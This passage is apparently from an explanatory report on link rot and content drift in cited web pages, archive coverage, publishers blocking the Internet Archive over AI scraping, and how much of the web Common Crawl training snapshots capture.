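Klein and colleagues extrapolated "one in five" from the Elsevier group to all scientific articles published in 2012. They count an article as affected if at least one of its links is dead or has no capture from within 14 days of publication. About 75% of the links had no such capture, so the figure depends heavily on how rarely archives had copied the pages in time, and it counts some articles as affected even though their sources never changed. The share is also calculated from all articles, including those that cite no web pages. Among the 2012 articles that do cite web pages, it rises to 70%.

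Jones and colleagues reused the same million links to measure drift. In August 2015 they requested the live version of each of the 313,591 pages whose cited text they had established, and 21% returned no content. Of the 241,091 pages whose text they could compare, 57,026 were identical and 184,065 were different. The claim that more than 75% of references have drifted comes from this comparison.

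That percentage counts any difference in the text, however small. The team also tried a threshold of 80, which gives a very different picture. Both columns treat dead links as failures:

| Year of the article | Text identical in 2015 | Score above 80 in 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | About 25% | About 60% for Elsevier and PMC, 70% for arXiv |
| 2009 | Not stated | About 40% for Elsevier and PMC, 60% for arXiv |

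The scores show that cited pages change quickly and keep changing, but not how many citations the changes damaged. About a third of the million links led to homepages. The most cited address, with 6,697 references, was the homepage of R, a free statistics program. If an author writes "we used R" and links to that page, the citation is still good after the site announces a new version. Jones and colleagues accept that drift may matter less for such links, and did not try to separate them from links to specific content.

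Massicotte and Botter looked at the kind of change in cited pages as well as at dead links. They extracted 11,437 links from 664 dissertations from 2011 to 2015 and found that 23% were dead. The share was 31% for dissertations from 2011 and 15% for those from 2015. They then opened 990 working links from 49 dissertations and compared each page with a Wayback Machine capture, if there was one. They recorded some change in 492, about half.

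| What had changed | Links | Share of the 990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design only, with the page still recognisable | 179 | 18% |
| Various or unclear, including faults in the capture | 148 | 15% |
| Content gone, or domain sold or for sale | 54 | 5% |
| Major change, or a site overhaul | 42 | 4% |
| Error page that returned a success code | 35 | 4% |
| A site that updates continually, such as Wikipedia | 34 | 3% |

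The most common change was a new design, which does not harm a citation. If only lost content, major changes and disguised error pages count as failures, 131 links failed, or 13%. If every unclear case also counts, the share is 28%. The sample is small and uneven, since two thirds of the links came from 16 arts dissertations, but this range is more useful than the headline figure of one half.

### Links in court opinions and law journals

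Legal writers attach each link to a specific claim, and editors check it before publication, so a person can usually tell whether a page still supports the footnote. Zittrain and colleagues used this to check whether the cited material was still there, a narrower question than Jones and colleagues asked.

A study found 555 links in Supreme Court opinions going back to 1996. In June 2013, 353 of them (63.6%) returned a page (HTTP status 200). Research assistants compared all 353 pages with the footnotes that cited them and found the cited material in 277. About half of the 555 links therefore no longer led to the cited material.

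The other 76 pages opened but were useless to someone checking the footnote. Of these, 32 redirected elsewhere, 29 were error pages that returned a success code, 10 were blank or had other faults, and only 5 were updated pages. Most of these failures were therefore link rot behind pages that still opened, which the soft 404 tests described earlier could largely catch. But Jones and colleagues describe the 50% as content drift and compare it with their own 76%, which makes the two results look much more alike than they are.

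In an earlier study, *Something Rotten in the State of Legal Citation* (2013), Liebler and Liebert found that 29% of the links in Supreme Court opinions from 1996 to 2010 no longer worked. They counted only links that returned an error. Zittrain and colleagues would have reported 36%, rather than 50%, if they had relied on status codes alone. About 7 of the 21 percentage points between the two studies therefore come from checking later and including two more years of opinions, and the other 14 come from opening the pages to check their content.

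In 2011 Justice Samuel Alito cited ssnat.com in a case about violent video games. The domain later changed hands, and Zittrain and colleagues found that its new owner had posted a joke message congratulating readers on not having cited the page in a Supreme Court opinion, as Alito had.

The same team checked three Harvard law journals in 2012 and reported that more than 70% of their links had lost the cited material. That is probably too high. The researchers drew a separate sample for each status code, which made errors far more common in the sample than in the journals. In the *Harvard Law Review*, 67% of all links returned a 200, but such links made up at most 38% of the sample. A fairer estimate multiplies the share of links that returned a 200 by the share of those that still led to the cited material:

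| Journal | Returned a 200 | Of those, still correct | Estimated share still correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Harvard Law Review* | 66.8% | 68% | 45% |
| *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* | 65.2% | 66% | 43% |
| *Harvard Human Rights Journal* | 59.9% | 64% | 38% |

By this calculation, 55% to 62% of the links had failed. The true figure may be slightly lower, since some links that returned an error to the script may have worked in a browser, but it is still higher than the Supreme Court's. Both results are more than a decade old, so they are a poor guide to opinions and articles published since.

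### Links in *The New York Times*

The largest study in which people judged the pages is *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* (Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain, 2021), published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. It examined links in *New York Times* articles from 1996 to mid-2019. The newspaper supplied 2,283,445 links to other sites from 553,693 articles. The researchers focused on the 72% that led to a specific page, because a link to a homepage seldom supports a particular fact.

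A script found that 25% of these links were dead, and that 53% of the articles with such links had at least one dead one. Link age explained much of the variation between the newspaper's sections. About 36% of links in Sports were dead, compared with 13% in The Upshot, a data journalism section. The average Sports link was nearly nine years old, while the average Upshot link was four.

The researchers then took a random sample of 4,500 links that still worked, and reviewers found that 13% no longer led to the information the article had referred to. One 2008 article about a congressional race had linked to a city council member's page. The link now led to the page of the district's current member, whom a reader could easily mistake for the politician in the story.

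| Year of the article | Dead links | Working links that had drifted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 72% | Not stated |
| 2008 | 43% | Not stated |
| 2009 | Not stated | 25% |
| 2018 | 6% | Not stated |
| 2019 | Not stated | 4% |

Across all years, 25% of links were dead and 13% of the 75% that still worked had drifted, so about 35% no longer led to what the journalist cited. Combining the 2008 and 2009 figures gives roughly 57% for articles about a decade old.

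### Why the estimates of drift differ so much

The studies seem to disagree widely about how often a working link has lost its content.

| Study | Links | What counted as a failure | Share of working links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and colleagues | Scientific articles | Any difference in the text | 76% |
| Massicotte and Botter | Dissertations | Any change, including a new design | 50% |
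| Zittrain and colleagues | Three law journals | Cited material missing | 32–36% |
| Zittrain and colleagues | Supreme Court opinions | Cited material missing | 22% |
| Bowers and colleagues | *New York Times* articles | Relevant information missing | 13% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of failure. When people looked for the cited information, between an eighth and a third of working links failed. Studies that counted any change as failure found higher rates. The lower range is the better starting point for estimating how many citations still support their claims, but it needs adjusting for age, since the *Times* figures rise from 4% for new links to 25% after about ten years.

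Reviewers could also make mistakes. In the Harvard study a single assistant judged each page, and the team tended to mark doubtful cases as missing. Only the studies by Jones and colleagues and by Massicotte and Botter compared pages with archived copies. A reviewer without a copy can see that a page is about the right subject, but may not notice that a number on it has changed. The lower figures may therefore leave out some of the drift that matters most.

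### Whether DOIs escape the problem

Published articles seldom change, so link rot is the main risk for citations of them. A DOI protects against link rot caused by a publisher reorganising its website. The reader's browser sends the DOI to a central service, which redirects the browser to the article's current address. When that address changes, the publisher updates one record and every citation that uses the DOI continues to work.

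The studies of scientific links provide no evidence on how well this works in practice. Klein and colleagues left out links to journal articles because they assumed that DOIs and special archives protect them, and Jones and colleagues used the same list. Their figures therefore cover only the web pages that scientists cite, not the availability of the articles.

The DOI contains no copy of the article, so the link works only as long as somebody maintains the record and keeps the file online. Jones and colleagues argue that publishers have a strong reason to do this because they depend on people using their collections. If a publisher closes, the article survives only if somebody else holds a copy. The archives LOCKSS, CLOCKSS and Portico preserve journals for this purpose, and the Keepers Registry lists which journals they hold. A valid DOI doesn't prove that any of them has the article,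 so someone who needs it to last should look up the journal in the registry.

University repositories, which hold theses, data and free copies of articles, are less durable than their purpose suggests. Macgregor and Davidson (2025), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, traced repositories through several registries and the Wayback Machine and classified more than a fifth of those in Europe as dead. In a large collection of research papers, they found about 12,000 works that relied on some 19,000 addresses in these dead repositories. Some works cited a repository that was already dead at the time of publication.

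Macgregor and Davidson count as dead what they call zombie repositories, which reopened at a new domain without redirecting the old addresses. The theses and data may still exist, but the citations no longer lead to them. The study measured dead addresses, not changed text, so its result is evidence only about link rot. Macgregor and Davidson also cite a 2022 study by Martin Klein and Lyudmila Balakireva as evidence that the technical systems meant to keep scholarly links working are unreliable.

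Authors also lose the protection of DOIs when they don't use them. Klein and colleagues found that articles fairly often link to a paper's address on the publisher's website instead of its DOI, and such a link can break when the publisher reorganises the site. Zittrain and colleagues found in 2014 that DOIs had not caught on in law, and that the main American guide to legal citation did not mention them.

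Most of the pages that a chatbot cites have no DOI and are unlikely to get one, because the owner of a blog or a council website would have to register each page and keep its record up to date for the benefit of strangers. Even then, the DOI would only keep the link working. If the owner rewrote the page, the link would lead to the new version instead of the one the chatbot cited.

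## Finding out whether an archived copy exists

When a cited page has disappeared or changed, the best evidence of what it contained is a copy that an archive made at the time. Looking for one takes a minute or two, and a program can do it for thousands of pages. The result can be misleading, because an archive may hold a useless copy, or a good one that the search doesn't find.

### Looking up a page

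The Wayback Machine is the place to start because it has by far the largest collection, more than a trillion captures. The reader removes any tracking codes from the end of the cited address, enters it, and looks for blue dots on the calendar. ChatGPT, for example, has often added a tag with its own name to the links it gives, and an archive can treat the tagged address as a separate page that it has never captured.

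For a long list of pages, querying the archive's index is easier. The index returns one line per capture, with its date, status code, file type and digest, a short code computed from the file's contents. Captures with the same digest hold identical files. Suppose the index lists captures of the council's flood report from February 2020, November 2020 and August 2021, and the first two have the same digest. Either of them almost certainly shows what a chatbot retrieved in June 2020. The different digest in August 2021 shows only that something in the file had changed by then, perhaps the number of homes or an item in the menu.

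If a page hasn't changed since the last visit, the archive may store a short note that points to the earlier copy instead of saving the page again. These notes have no status code in the index, so a script that keeps only lines marked 200 discards good evidence that a copy exists.

Other archives may hold a page that the Wayback Machine lacks, and the Memento protocol lets a program search many of them together. Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson published the specification in 2013 as an extension of HTTP, the system of requests and replies that browsers use. A program sends the page's address and a date to a service called a TimeGate, which redirects it to a capture from around that date. The capture comes with the time the archive made it. The program can also request a TimeMap, which lists all the captures of a page with their dates and locations.

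Because many archives follow the same rules, a program called an aggregator can send the same request to all of them and merge the lists of captures they return. MemGator, a free aggregator from Old Dominion University, runs on an ordinary computer. Asking every archive is seldom necessary. AlSum, Weigle and colleagues (2013), in *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language*, studied twelve public archives and found that asking only the three most likely to hold a page still produced the full list of captures 84% of the time. Which archives are most likely depends on the page. For example, Portugal's national web archive is more likely than Iceland's to hold a Portuguese newspaper.

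The date that matters is usually the day the author or chatbot read the page. Archives tend to return the capture nearest that date, but the page may have been edited in between. If a chatbot cited the flood report in May 2021, the nearest capture is from August, but the council might have changed the figure in June. It is safer to compare the last capture before the date with the first one after it, as Jones and colleagues do. If the number of homes differs between them, neither copy proves which figure the page gave in May.

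The Wayback Machine also automatically opens the nearest capture when it has none for the requested date. A link that specifies May 2021 may open a copy from 2024, so the date to record is the one in the address of the page that opens.

The last step is to read the capture and find the cited passage. A blue dot may mark a soft 404, a login form or a page that never loaded its text. In June 2020, Twitter switched all its users to a new design that most archives could not copy. *Replaying Archived Twitter* (Garg, Jayanetti and colleagues, 2021) describes captures that show the site's "Something went wrong" message where the tweets should be. Images need extra care because an archive often collects them on a different day from the text. In *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel found that at most 17.9% of the captured pages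 they studied were complete and had parts from consistent dates. A number in the text of a capture is therefore better evidence than a number in an image of a chart.

An empty result doesn't always mean that no copy exists. The archive may have hidden its copies at the owner's request, in which case the Wayback Machine reports that the address "has been excluded". It may also have refused the lookup. On 15 September 2026 the Internet Archive told users that it had added protections to the Wayback Machine after waves of automated traffic. A script that sends too many requests may now be refused and count the refusals as missing captures, so it should record refusals, exclusions and empty results separately and retry the refusals slowly. Some national libraries, including Denmark's, collect their country's websites but restrict who may see them, so their copies may not show up in a public search.

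If no archived copy exists, the text may still be online at a new address. Searching for the title or a distinctive sentence sometimes finds it. FABLE, a University of Michigan project, tries to locate moved pages automatically. Wikipedia editors have the most experience repairing broken links. The Turn All References Blue project has fixed more than 30 million of them on hundreds of wikis, using two bots and the Wayback Machine.

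### How many dead pages have a copy

In April 2026 the Internet Archive published a check of all 5.4 million addresses in Pew's study against the Wayback Machine. They include the million random pages described earlier and addresses from the government, news and Wikipedia parts of the study. In *Lost, but Preserved*, a workshop paper on the same research, Alam and Graham explain that they took each page's live status from Pew's data, then looked up whether the Wayback Machine held the page and the date of its first capture.

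| State of the page | Share of addresses | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserved (live, with a copy) | 56% | 3 million |
| Endangered (live, no copy) | 18% | 970,000 |
| Rescued (dead, with a copy) | 16% | 860,000 |
| Vanished (dead, no copy) | About 10% | 540,000 |

In total, 26% of the addresses were dead, and the Wayback Machine had copies of about 60% of those. The post's summary line and the Internet Archive's help page about publishers both give the rescue rate as roughly 15% of dead pages, which greatly understates what the archive saved. In the detailed figures, the rescued pages are 16% of all the pages, dead or alive.

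The share of dead pages with an archived copy also depends heavily on the sample. In Pew's random sample of a million pages, 27% were dead, and the archive had copies of only about half of those (13% of the sample). Among the sample's dead pages from 2013, it had copies of 38%.

Links from the news did far better. Of the 88,000 links the team collected from *New York Times* pages published in 2013, 40% were dead but only about 2% had vanished. The researchers point out that these links came from pages already in the Wayback Machine, and an archive that captures a page is more likely to capture the pages it links to. Old Dominion University's sample is the extreme case because it came from the archive's own index. Every dead page in it has a capture, so it can't be used to estimate how many pages vanish.

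Nearly all the dead pages from 2021 to 2023 in Pew's random sample have copies in the Wayback Machine. Alam and Graham, of the Internet Archive, caution that this is largely because the sample and the copies both came from Common Crawl, a problem they call "data contamination". Readers can still use the copies, but the high share doesn't show how well the archive covers pages that Common Crawl missed.

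Pew's yearly figures allow a rough correction. The shares of dead pages add up to 250 percentage points for 2013 to 2020 and 45 for 2021 to 2023. Dead pages with an archived copy made up 13% of all pages, which is 143 points over the eleven years. If nearly all the dead pages from the last three years were archived, about 98 points remain for the earlier years, or 39% of the 250. So for random pages from 2013 to 2020, the Wayback Machine probably held about two in five of the dead ones, and nearly a fifth of all the pages were neither live nor archived. That fifth is about twice the headline figure of one in ten, and it is the better guide to an ordinary page that no newspaper or encyclopedia linked to.

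The researchers did not look for soft 404s, which are error pages served with a success code, and these also distort the figures. A live address that now returns one counts as preserved or endangered although its content is gone, and an archived capture of one can count as a rescue. Both mistakes make the archive's coverage look better than it is, and Zhang's tests suggest such pages are fairly common.

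The rule for dead pages probably errs in the other direction. The Internet Archive counts every error code as death, so it treats a page as dead even if the site merely refused Pew's program, whereas Pew counts that page as alive. Some of the rescued pages may therefore still be online for a reader with an ordinary browser. The different rules may also help explain why, by subtraction, about a quarter of the government, news and Wikipedia addresses were dead in the Internet Archive's figures, while Pew found only 5% to 11% of such links dead. The Internet Archive also counted each address once, so a working page that many sites link to has less influence on its figure.

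The check covered only the Wayback Machine, and counting copies in smaller archives would slightly reduce the number of vanished pages. It also relied on 2023 data about which pages were still online. Some of the endangered pages will have gone offline since then, and if a quarter of them did so before being archived, the vanished share would have risen from 10% to 14–15%.

### Which pages archives miss

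In *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (2011), Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues took addresses from a web directory, a bookmarking site, a link-shortening service and search engines, and looked for each one in the public archives. Between 35% and 90% had at least one copy, depending on the source of the addresses. The range is wide because people save and share links to pages that are already well known, and archives reach those pages first.

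The Internet Archive says it cannot copy everything, for reasons that include limited resources, heavy use of JavaScript, blocks on robots, logins, paywalls and finding pages too late. Each affects some kinds of page more than others.

Pages deep within a site are less likely to be archived because crawlers find pages by following links, and a crawler may use up its allowance for a site before it reaches a report five clicks from the homepage. Alkwai, Nelson and Weigle (2015), in *How Well Are Arabic Websites Archived?*, found that 46% of the 300,646 Arabic pages they gathered had no archived copy. Most of the archived pages were near the top level of their sites. Deeper pages also disappear much sooner than homepages, so the pages that citations usually lead to seem more likely both to disappear early and to have no archived copy.

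Pages built by scripts can be hard to archive. Many sites send the browser a nearly empty page and a JavaScript program that then fetches the text. A simple crawler saves only the nearly empty page. Brunelle, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of JavaScript on Archivability*, tested three archiving tools on two sets of pages. All three tools made a perfect copy of only 4.2% of the pages people had shared on Twitter, compared with 34.2% of those librarians had chosen for collections. More than half of the pages from 2012 already used scripts to load some of their content. Crawlers that run a real browser handle these pages better, but they are slower and cost more per page.

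An archive's crawler normally gets only the part of a paywalled or login-protected page that is shown to visitors who haven't subscribed or logged in, which may be a headline and one paragraph. The Wayback Machine can therefore list dozens of successful captures of a newspaper story without holding the part that somebody cited. Much of social media is behind a login, and platforms can also block archives entirely, as Reddit has done.

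Whether a page has been archived also depends on its language and country. In a follow-up study in 2017, Alkwai, Nelson and Weigle compared pages in four languages and found copies of 72% of the English pages, 53% of the Arabic, 36% of the Danish and 33% of the Korean. Their earlier work suggests part of the reason. Pages listed in DMOZ, a large international web directory, were more likely to be archived, while pages that had only an Arab country's domain or only a server in an Arab country were less likely. The Danish figure probably understates how many pages are archived, because Denmark's national archive is closed to the general public.

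These studies are old, and the archives are much larger now, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's web. The ranking is more likely to still hold, with prominent English-language homepages archived most often and deep pages in other languages least often.

Archives can also break down. *Wayback Machine*, Wikipedia's article on the service, reports that captures of news publications fell by 87% between May and October 2025 because of trouble with some archiving projects. A gap in a newspaper's captures during those months is therefore weak evidence that the newspaper blocked crawlers. To find pages sooner, the Internet Archive takes in lists of links from the news-monitoring projects MediaCloud and GDELT and from Wikipedia's feed of edits. More recently it joined IndexNow, which notifies it soon after a page is created or updated.

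### How sites shut archives out

Since 2025 many news publishers, along with Reddit, have restricted the Internet Archive's access to their pages because they fear AI companies will take their text from the archive. Sites use different measures, though news reports often call them all blocking, and each measure leaves different traces for someone looking for a copy.

| Measure | How it works | New captures | Old captures |
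| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request in robots.txt | A text file on the site asks certain crawlers to stay away | Stop only if the archive complies | Normally stay visible |
| Technical block | The site's server refuses the crawler's requests | Stop, or record only errors | Normally stay visible |
| Exclusion from the interface | The archive agrees not to show the pages | Hidden from the public, if the archive makes any | Hidden from the public |

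*The New York Times* uses the first two measures. It confirmed that it was "hard blocking" the Internet Archive's crawlers, and at the end of 2025 it added one of them to its robots.txt file, according to *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, a Techdirt opinion piece that quotes the original reporting at length.

*The Guardian* removed its articles from the Wayback Machine's URL search and from the Internet Archive's APIs, which let programs request material in bulk. Its regional homepages and topic pages still appear. The *Des Moines Register*, owned by USA Today Co., has gone further, and a search for its URLs returns only a message saying they are excluded.

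Compliance with a robots.txt file is voluntary, and the Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would no longer always obey such files. According to *Fighting AI training*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, the Archive does seem to comply with the recent requests, for example on the websites of *El País* and *Le Monde*.

The best count of the restrictions comes from the Nieman Journalism Lab, a Harvard publication about the news industry. For *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) searched robots.txt files for the names of crawlers associated with the archive.

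| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites that ask at least one of the crawlers to stay away | 241 | 382 |
| Countries | 9 | 10 |
| Crawler names in the search | 4 | 7 |

Of the 382 sites, 342 are local news outlets and 93% are in the United States. Many belong to a few large chains, including USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. The lab put USA Today Co.'s share of the sites at 87% in January and about 80% in May.

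The increase of 141 sites partly reflects a wider search. The January count came from a database of 1,167 news sites kept by the journalist Ben Welsh. By May the reporters had also checked some other sites themselves and added Heritrix, the Internet Archive's crawling software, to the list of names. Some of the added sites may already have had restrictions in January, so the two totals don't measure how fast the practice spread.

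One of the names on the list is also doubtful. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told the reporters that the service does not use three crawlers commonly attributed to it, all of them variants of "ia_archiver". Deck and Tameez still counted one of these because publishers block it believing it belongs to the archive. This made no difference for the USA Today Co. sites, since each of them also named a crawler that the archive does use. It matters more for another widely quoted figure, from WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), which reports an analysis in which 23 major news sites blocked "ia_archiverbot", one of the three that Graham says his service does not use. Blocking that name shows what the publishers wanted, but on its own it probably did not stop any crawling.

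None of these numbers measures lost pages. A site in the count may still have recent captures if another organisation's crawler visited it. Some sites outside the count may have technical blocks that aren't listed in any public file. The dates of a newspaper's latest successful captures are a better guide to whether it is still being copied. If a recent story from one of these publishers has no capture, that is weak evidence that a chatbot made up the address.

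### The dispute over AI use

The publishers argue that the Wayback Machine gives away what they are trying to sell or protect. A newspaper can block an AI company's crawler on its own site, but the company can still collect the same articles if they are in a free public archive. A spokesperson for *The New York Times* objected that the service gives users, including AI companies, "unfettered access to Times content" without the newspaper's permission. *The Guardian* acted after its access logs showed frequent visits from the archive. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, called the Wayback Machine an amazing resource, but said that whatever a publisher puts there will reach the big AI companies and many smaller developers.

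Part of the reason is financial. The *Times* and several other newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, and Reddit sells access to its users' posts to AI developers. Owners who want a court or a customer to put a price on their text have an interest in cutting off free access to it. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told Deck and Tameez that protecting intellectual property matters more to news publishers as their profit margins shrink.

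The Internet Archive says it already guards that route. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham wrote that the Wayback Machine is for human readers, and that his team limits request rates, filters and monitors traffic, and responds to new patterns of scraping. The archive's terms of use allow only scholarship and research, and it also works with Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, Graham calls the publishers' reasoning "unfounded", arguing that any risk comes from the archive's interfaces, which it controls, and not from copying pages.

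The argument depends partly on whether AI companies have actually taken articles this way. No news publisher has confirmed a case to the Nieman Lab, and *The Guardian* acknowledges that it acted as a precaution. The Internet Archive's help page cites Deck as having explained that the concerns are unfounded, but in the quote he said only that the publishers had acted out of fear and had no direct evidence that it had happened to them. Publishers could hardly have such evidence, because requests to the Wayback Machine appear in the archive's logs, not theirs.

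When Reddit announced its block in 2025, it said that it had caught AI companies scraping its data from the Wayback Machine, according to a report in *The Verge* that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Some archived text has certainly reached language models by another path. In 2023 *The Washington Post* analysed C4, a collection of web text that Google made from Common Crawl, and the Wayback Machine's domain ranked 187th among about 15 million. The ranking doesn't show whose pages were included, and it predates the archive's present controls, but it makes the publishers' fear more reasonable than the phrase "no confirmed scraping" suggests.

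Blocking the archive may not solve the publishers' problem, because AI companies can still try to collect articles from the publishers' own sites. heise online notes that publishers have complained for months about AI crawlers that ignore robots.txt. The archive's crawler identifies itself and appears to obey robots.txt, so it is much easier to keep out than a scraper that hides. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University, thinks Common Crawl and the Internet Archive have become "collateral damage" as people try to avoid being controlled by language models.

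Blocking archivists hurts people who need old news. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a local newsletter in New York State, wrote in a petition signed by more than 200 journalists that he depends on archived stories from outlets that have closed or barely function. Graham recalls a senior researcher at *The New York Times* telling him that the Wayback Machine had material the newspaper could not find in its own archives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that shutting out non-profit archivists is the wrong response, whatever the courts decide about AI training. It also thinks there is a strong case that such training is lawful, though the publishers disagree. The damage is likely to grow, because the loss only becomes visible once a site closes, and most of the blocking sites are local newspapers, which have been closing in large numbers.

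*The Guardian* negotiated limits with the archive that left its landing pages visible, which shows that partial access is possible. But this does not help a reader who needs an article. If the publisher let the crawler in, an archive could in principle keep collecting copies and withhold them for some years, which would protect the publisher's sales and preserve the record.

The dispute had spread beyond newspapers by the second half of 2026. On 4 August the Internet Archive joined EFF and other groups in asking the governor of New York to veto the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which they feared would harm useful crawlers along with abusive ones. In September the archive reported waves of automated traffic, which give the publishers' worry some support, although the traffic alone does not show who sent it. In late November *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* (Fines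 Schlumberger, 2026) described the same strain on other free collections, including Wikipedia, public software libraries and open scientific repositories, as AI developers' demand for their contents rises.

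## Working out what a training snapshot has lost

A language model may lack a fact because the page that stated it is missing from the training snapshot. Some pages go offline before any crawler visits them. Some owners block the crawler or later ask for their text to be removed. Some datasets store only addresses, so each user has to download the contents again, and part of them is gone by then. Each kind of loss leaves different traces, which help identify the cause.

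| Cause of the loss | What remains | Where the text may survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page died before any crawl reached it | Perhaps its address, in links from other pages | In another archive, or on pages that quoted it |
| The owner blocked the crawler | A rule in the site's robots.txt file, or a refusal | On the site itself |
| The owner asked for removal after the crawl | A gap in the crawl's index | In the older crawl files |
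| The item behind a stored address disappeared | The address, and often a caption | With people who downloaded it earlier |

### Pages that die before a crawl reaches them

Suppose a crawler makes one pass over the web each month. Whether it ever captures a new page depends on three chances:

- p, the chance that the page is still alive at the first crawl after its publication
- r, the chance that a live page survives from one crawl to the next
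- q, the chance that a crawl captures a page that is alive

The first crawl captures the page with chance qp. For the first capture to come at the second crawl, the page must be alive at the first (p), escape it (1 − q), survive another month (r) and then be caught (q), which gives qp × (1 − q)r. Each further month multiplies the chance by (1 − q)r again, and the whole series adds up to

P(captured) = qp / (1 − (1 − q)r)

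The page is alive at successive crawls with chances p, pr, pr² and so on, and each crawl captures a live page with chance q. So

expected captures = qp / (1 − r)

If a page has a half-life of one year, r is the twelfth root of 0.5, or 0.944. Pages appear throughout the month and wait about half a month for their first crawl, so p is roughly the square root of r, or 0.972. With q = 0.1, the chance of capture is 0.0972 / 0.1505, or 65%, and the expected number of captures is 0.0972 / 0.0561, or 1.7. The same calculation for other half-lives gives:

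| Half-life | Chance of at least one capture | Expected captures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 31% | 0.4 |
| 1 year | 65% | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 85% | 5.2 |
| 9 years | 94% | 15.6 |

These inputs are illustrative. The values of one year and nine years are close to the Old Dominion group's figures for deeper pages and homepages, which cover only pages that had already disappeared, and q = 0.1 is just a round number. The formula also assumes that pages disappear at a constant rate. Real pages disappear fastest when they are young, so more of them probably escape capture than the table shows.

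Variation in q between pages matters even more. If half of all pages have a q of 0.2 and crawlers never visit the other half, the average q is still 0.1 and the average one-year page still has 1.7 captures, but the share of pages ever captured falls from 65% to 40%. A large number of captures is therefore weak evidence that a crawl has covered most pages.

The formula probably overestimates captures for long-lived pages, because Common Crawl visits unchanging pages less often. A stable page with a nine-year half-life would have fewer than 16 captures.

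### How deduplication changes the weights

The raw crawl files contain nine times as many copies of the nine-year page as of the one-year page. Training a model on those files would use the nine-year page nine times as often, although the two pages counted equally when they were published.

Developers usually remove duplicates. If they keep one copy per address, each page's weight depends only on its chance of being captured at least once, so the nine-year page has about 1.5 times the weight of the one-year page (94% against 65%). Deduplication therefore removes most of the advantage of long-lived pages, but it can't recover the 35% of one-year pages that no crawl caught.

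The result also depends on what counts as a duplicate. If a developer removes only identical texts, the snapshot keeps one copy of a page that never changed but two of the council's flood report, one with 400 homes and one with 650. Removing near-identical texts as well would probably leave only one version of the report. If the developer processes the oldest crawl first and keeps the first copy found, that version will have the earlier, wrong number.

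*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of several training datasets, found that repeated texts were roughly ten times as common as repeated addresses. The same text often appears at many addresses, so removing duplicates by address alone leaves most of the repetition in place.

### How much of the web Common Crawl captures

An archive can estimate its own q by comparing its crawls, as Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) show in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*. A page from one crawl reappears in a later one only if it survived and the crawler caught it again. If c is the share of reachable pages that each crawl captures and α is the share that survives a year, the overlap between two crawls t years apart should be

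overlap = c × αᵗ

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. Its slope gives the survival rate, and its height at t = 0 gives the coverage.

The method was applied to 15 crawls of German university websites made between 2013 and 2021. Each crawl captured about 46% of the pages it could have reached, and 73% of addresses survived each year, a half-life of about 2.2 years. With those values and two crawls a year, the capture formula gives a page a 79% chance of being captured at least once, so about a fifth of the pages would have disappeared without being copied, even in an archive devoted to one small part of the web. The estimate covers only pages the crawler could have reached, so it leaves out reports that no other page linked to.

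Common Crawl is harder to model. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) derived capture formulas that match the two above when p equals r, and tested them on Common Crawl's domains from 2020 to 2025. They estimated coverage and survival in two ways, from the overlap between pairs of crawls and from the growth in the total number of distinct domains. The two estimates disagreed, which means that domains don't all behave alike. A model in which about 40% of domains appear in every crawl and the rest come and go fitted much better. But a domain counts as captured if the crawler fetched a single page from it, so these results are of little use for estimating the chance that a crawl captured any one page.

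The figures for individual pages are much lower. Common Crawl (2025) said its crawler chooses from a frontier (a list of known addresses) of more than a trillion pages. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages, about 0.2% of the frontier, including 0.7 billion at addresses the crawler had never visited before. With q = 0.002, the formula gives a page that lasts one year a 3% chance of ever being captured, and a page that lasts nine years a 24% chance. The frontier presumably contains many dead addresses and near-copies, and the crawler favours well-linked sites, so the chance is probably much higher for a page that people read.

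In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), who works at Common Crawl, studied what the crawler misses on sites it already knows. He measured the share of each site's captured pages that passed a filter for text suitable for training. Assuming that the site's uncrawled pages would pass at the same rate, he estimated that the crawl of February and March 2024 missed 58 million suitable pages.

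Half of those pages were on sites where the crawler had fetched less than a fifth of the known addresses. The gap was largest for news publishers and scholarly repositories, and British sites (.uk) accounted for 23% of it, although they were 6.1% of the sites. Across 5.7 million sites, the crawler's coverage of a site had almost no correlation with the quality of its pages (−0.08). Ostendorff doesn't consider this a defect, since Common Crawl set out to sample the web in general, not to choose text for language models. A page that one crawl misses may turn up in another, so the 58 million are not all necessarily lost for good.

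Whole sites are missing too. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, compared the domains in Common Crawl's July to September 2026 crawls with national registries. The crawls contained 13% of registered domains in Germany, 18% in Hungary, 23% in the Czech Republic and 24% in Slovakia. Many registered domains have no website, so Lawenda also sampled 10,000 Slovak domains at random. Of these, 7,787 answered a request and 2,254 were on Common Crawl's list. Common Crawl had captured at most 29% of the working sites during those three months.

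A capture can also be incomplete. Common Crawl cut off files at 1 MiB until March 2025 and has cut them at 5 MiB since, so the end of a very long page may be missing even though the index lists a successful capture.

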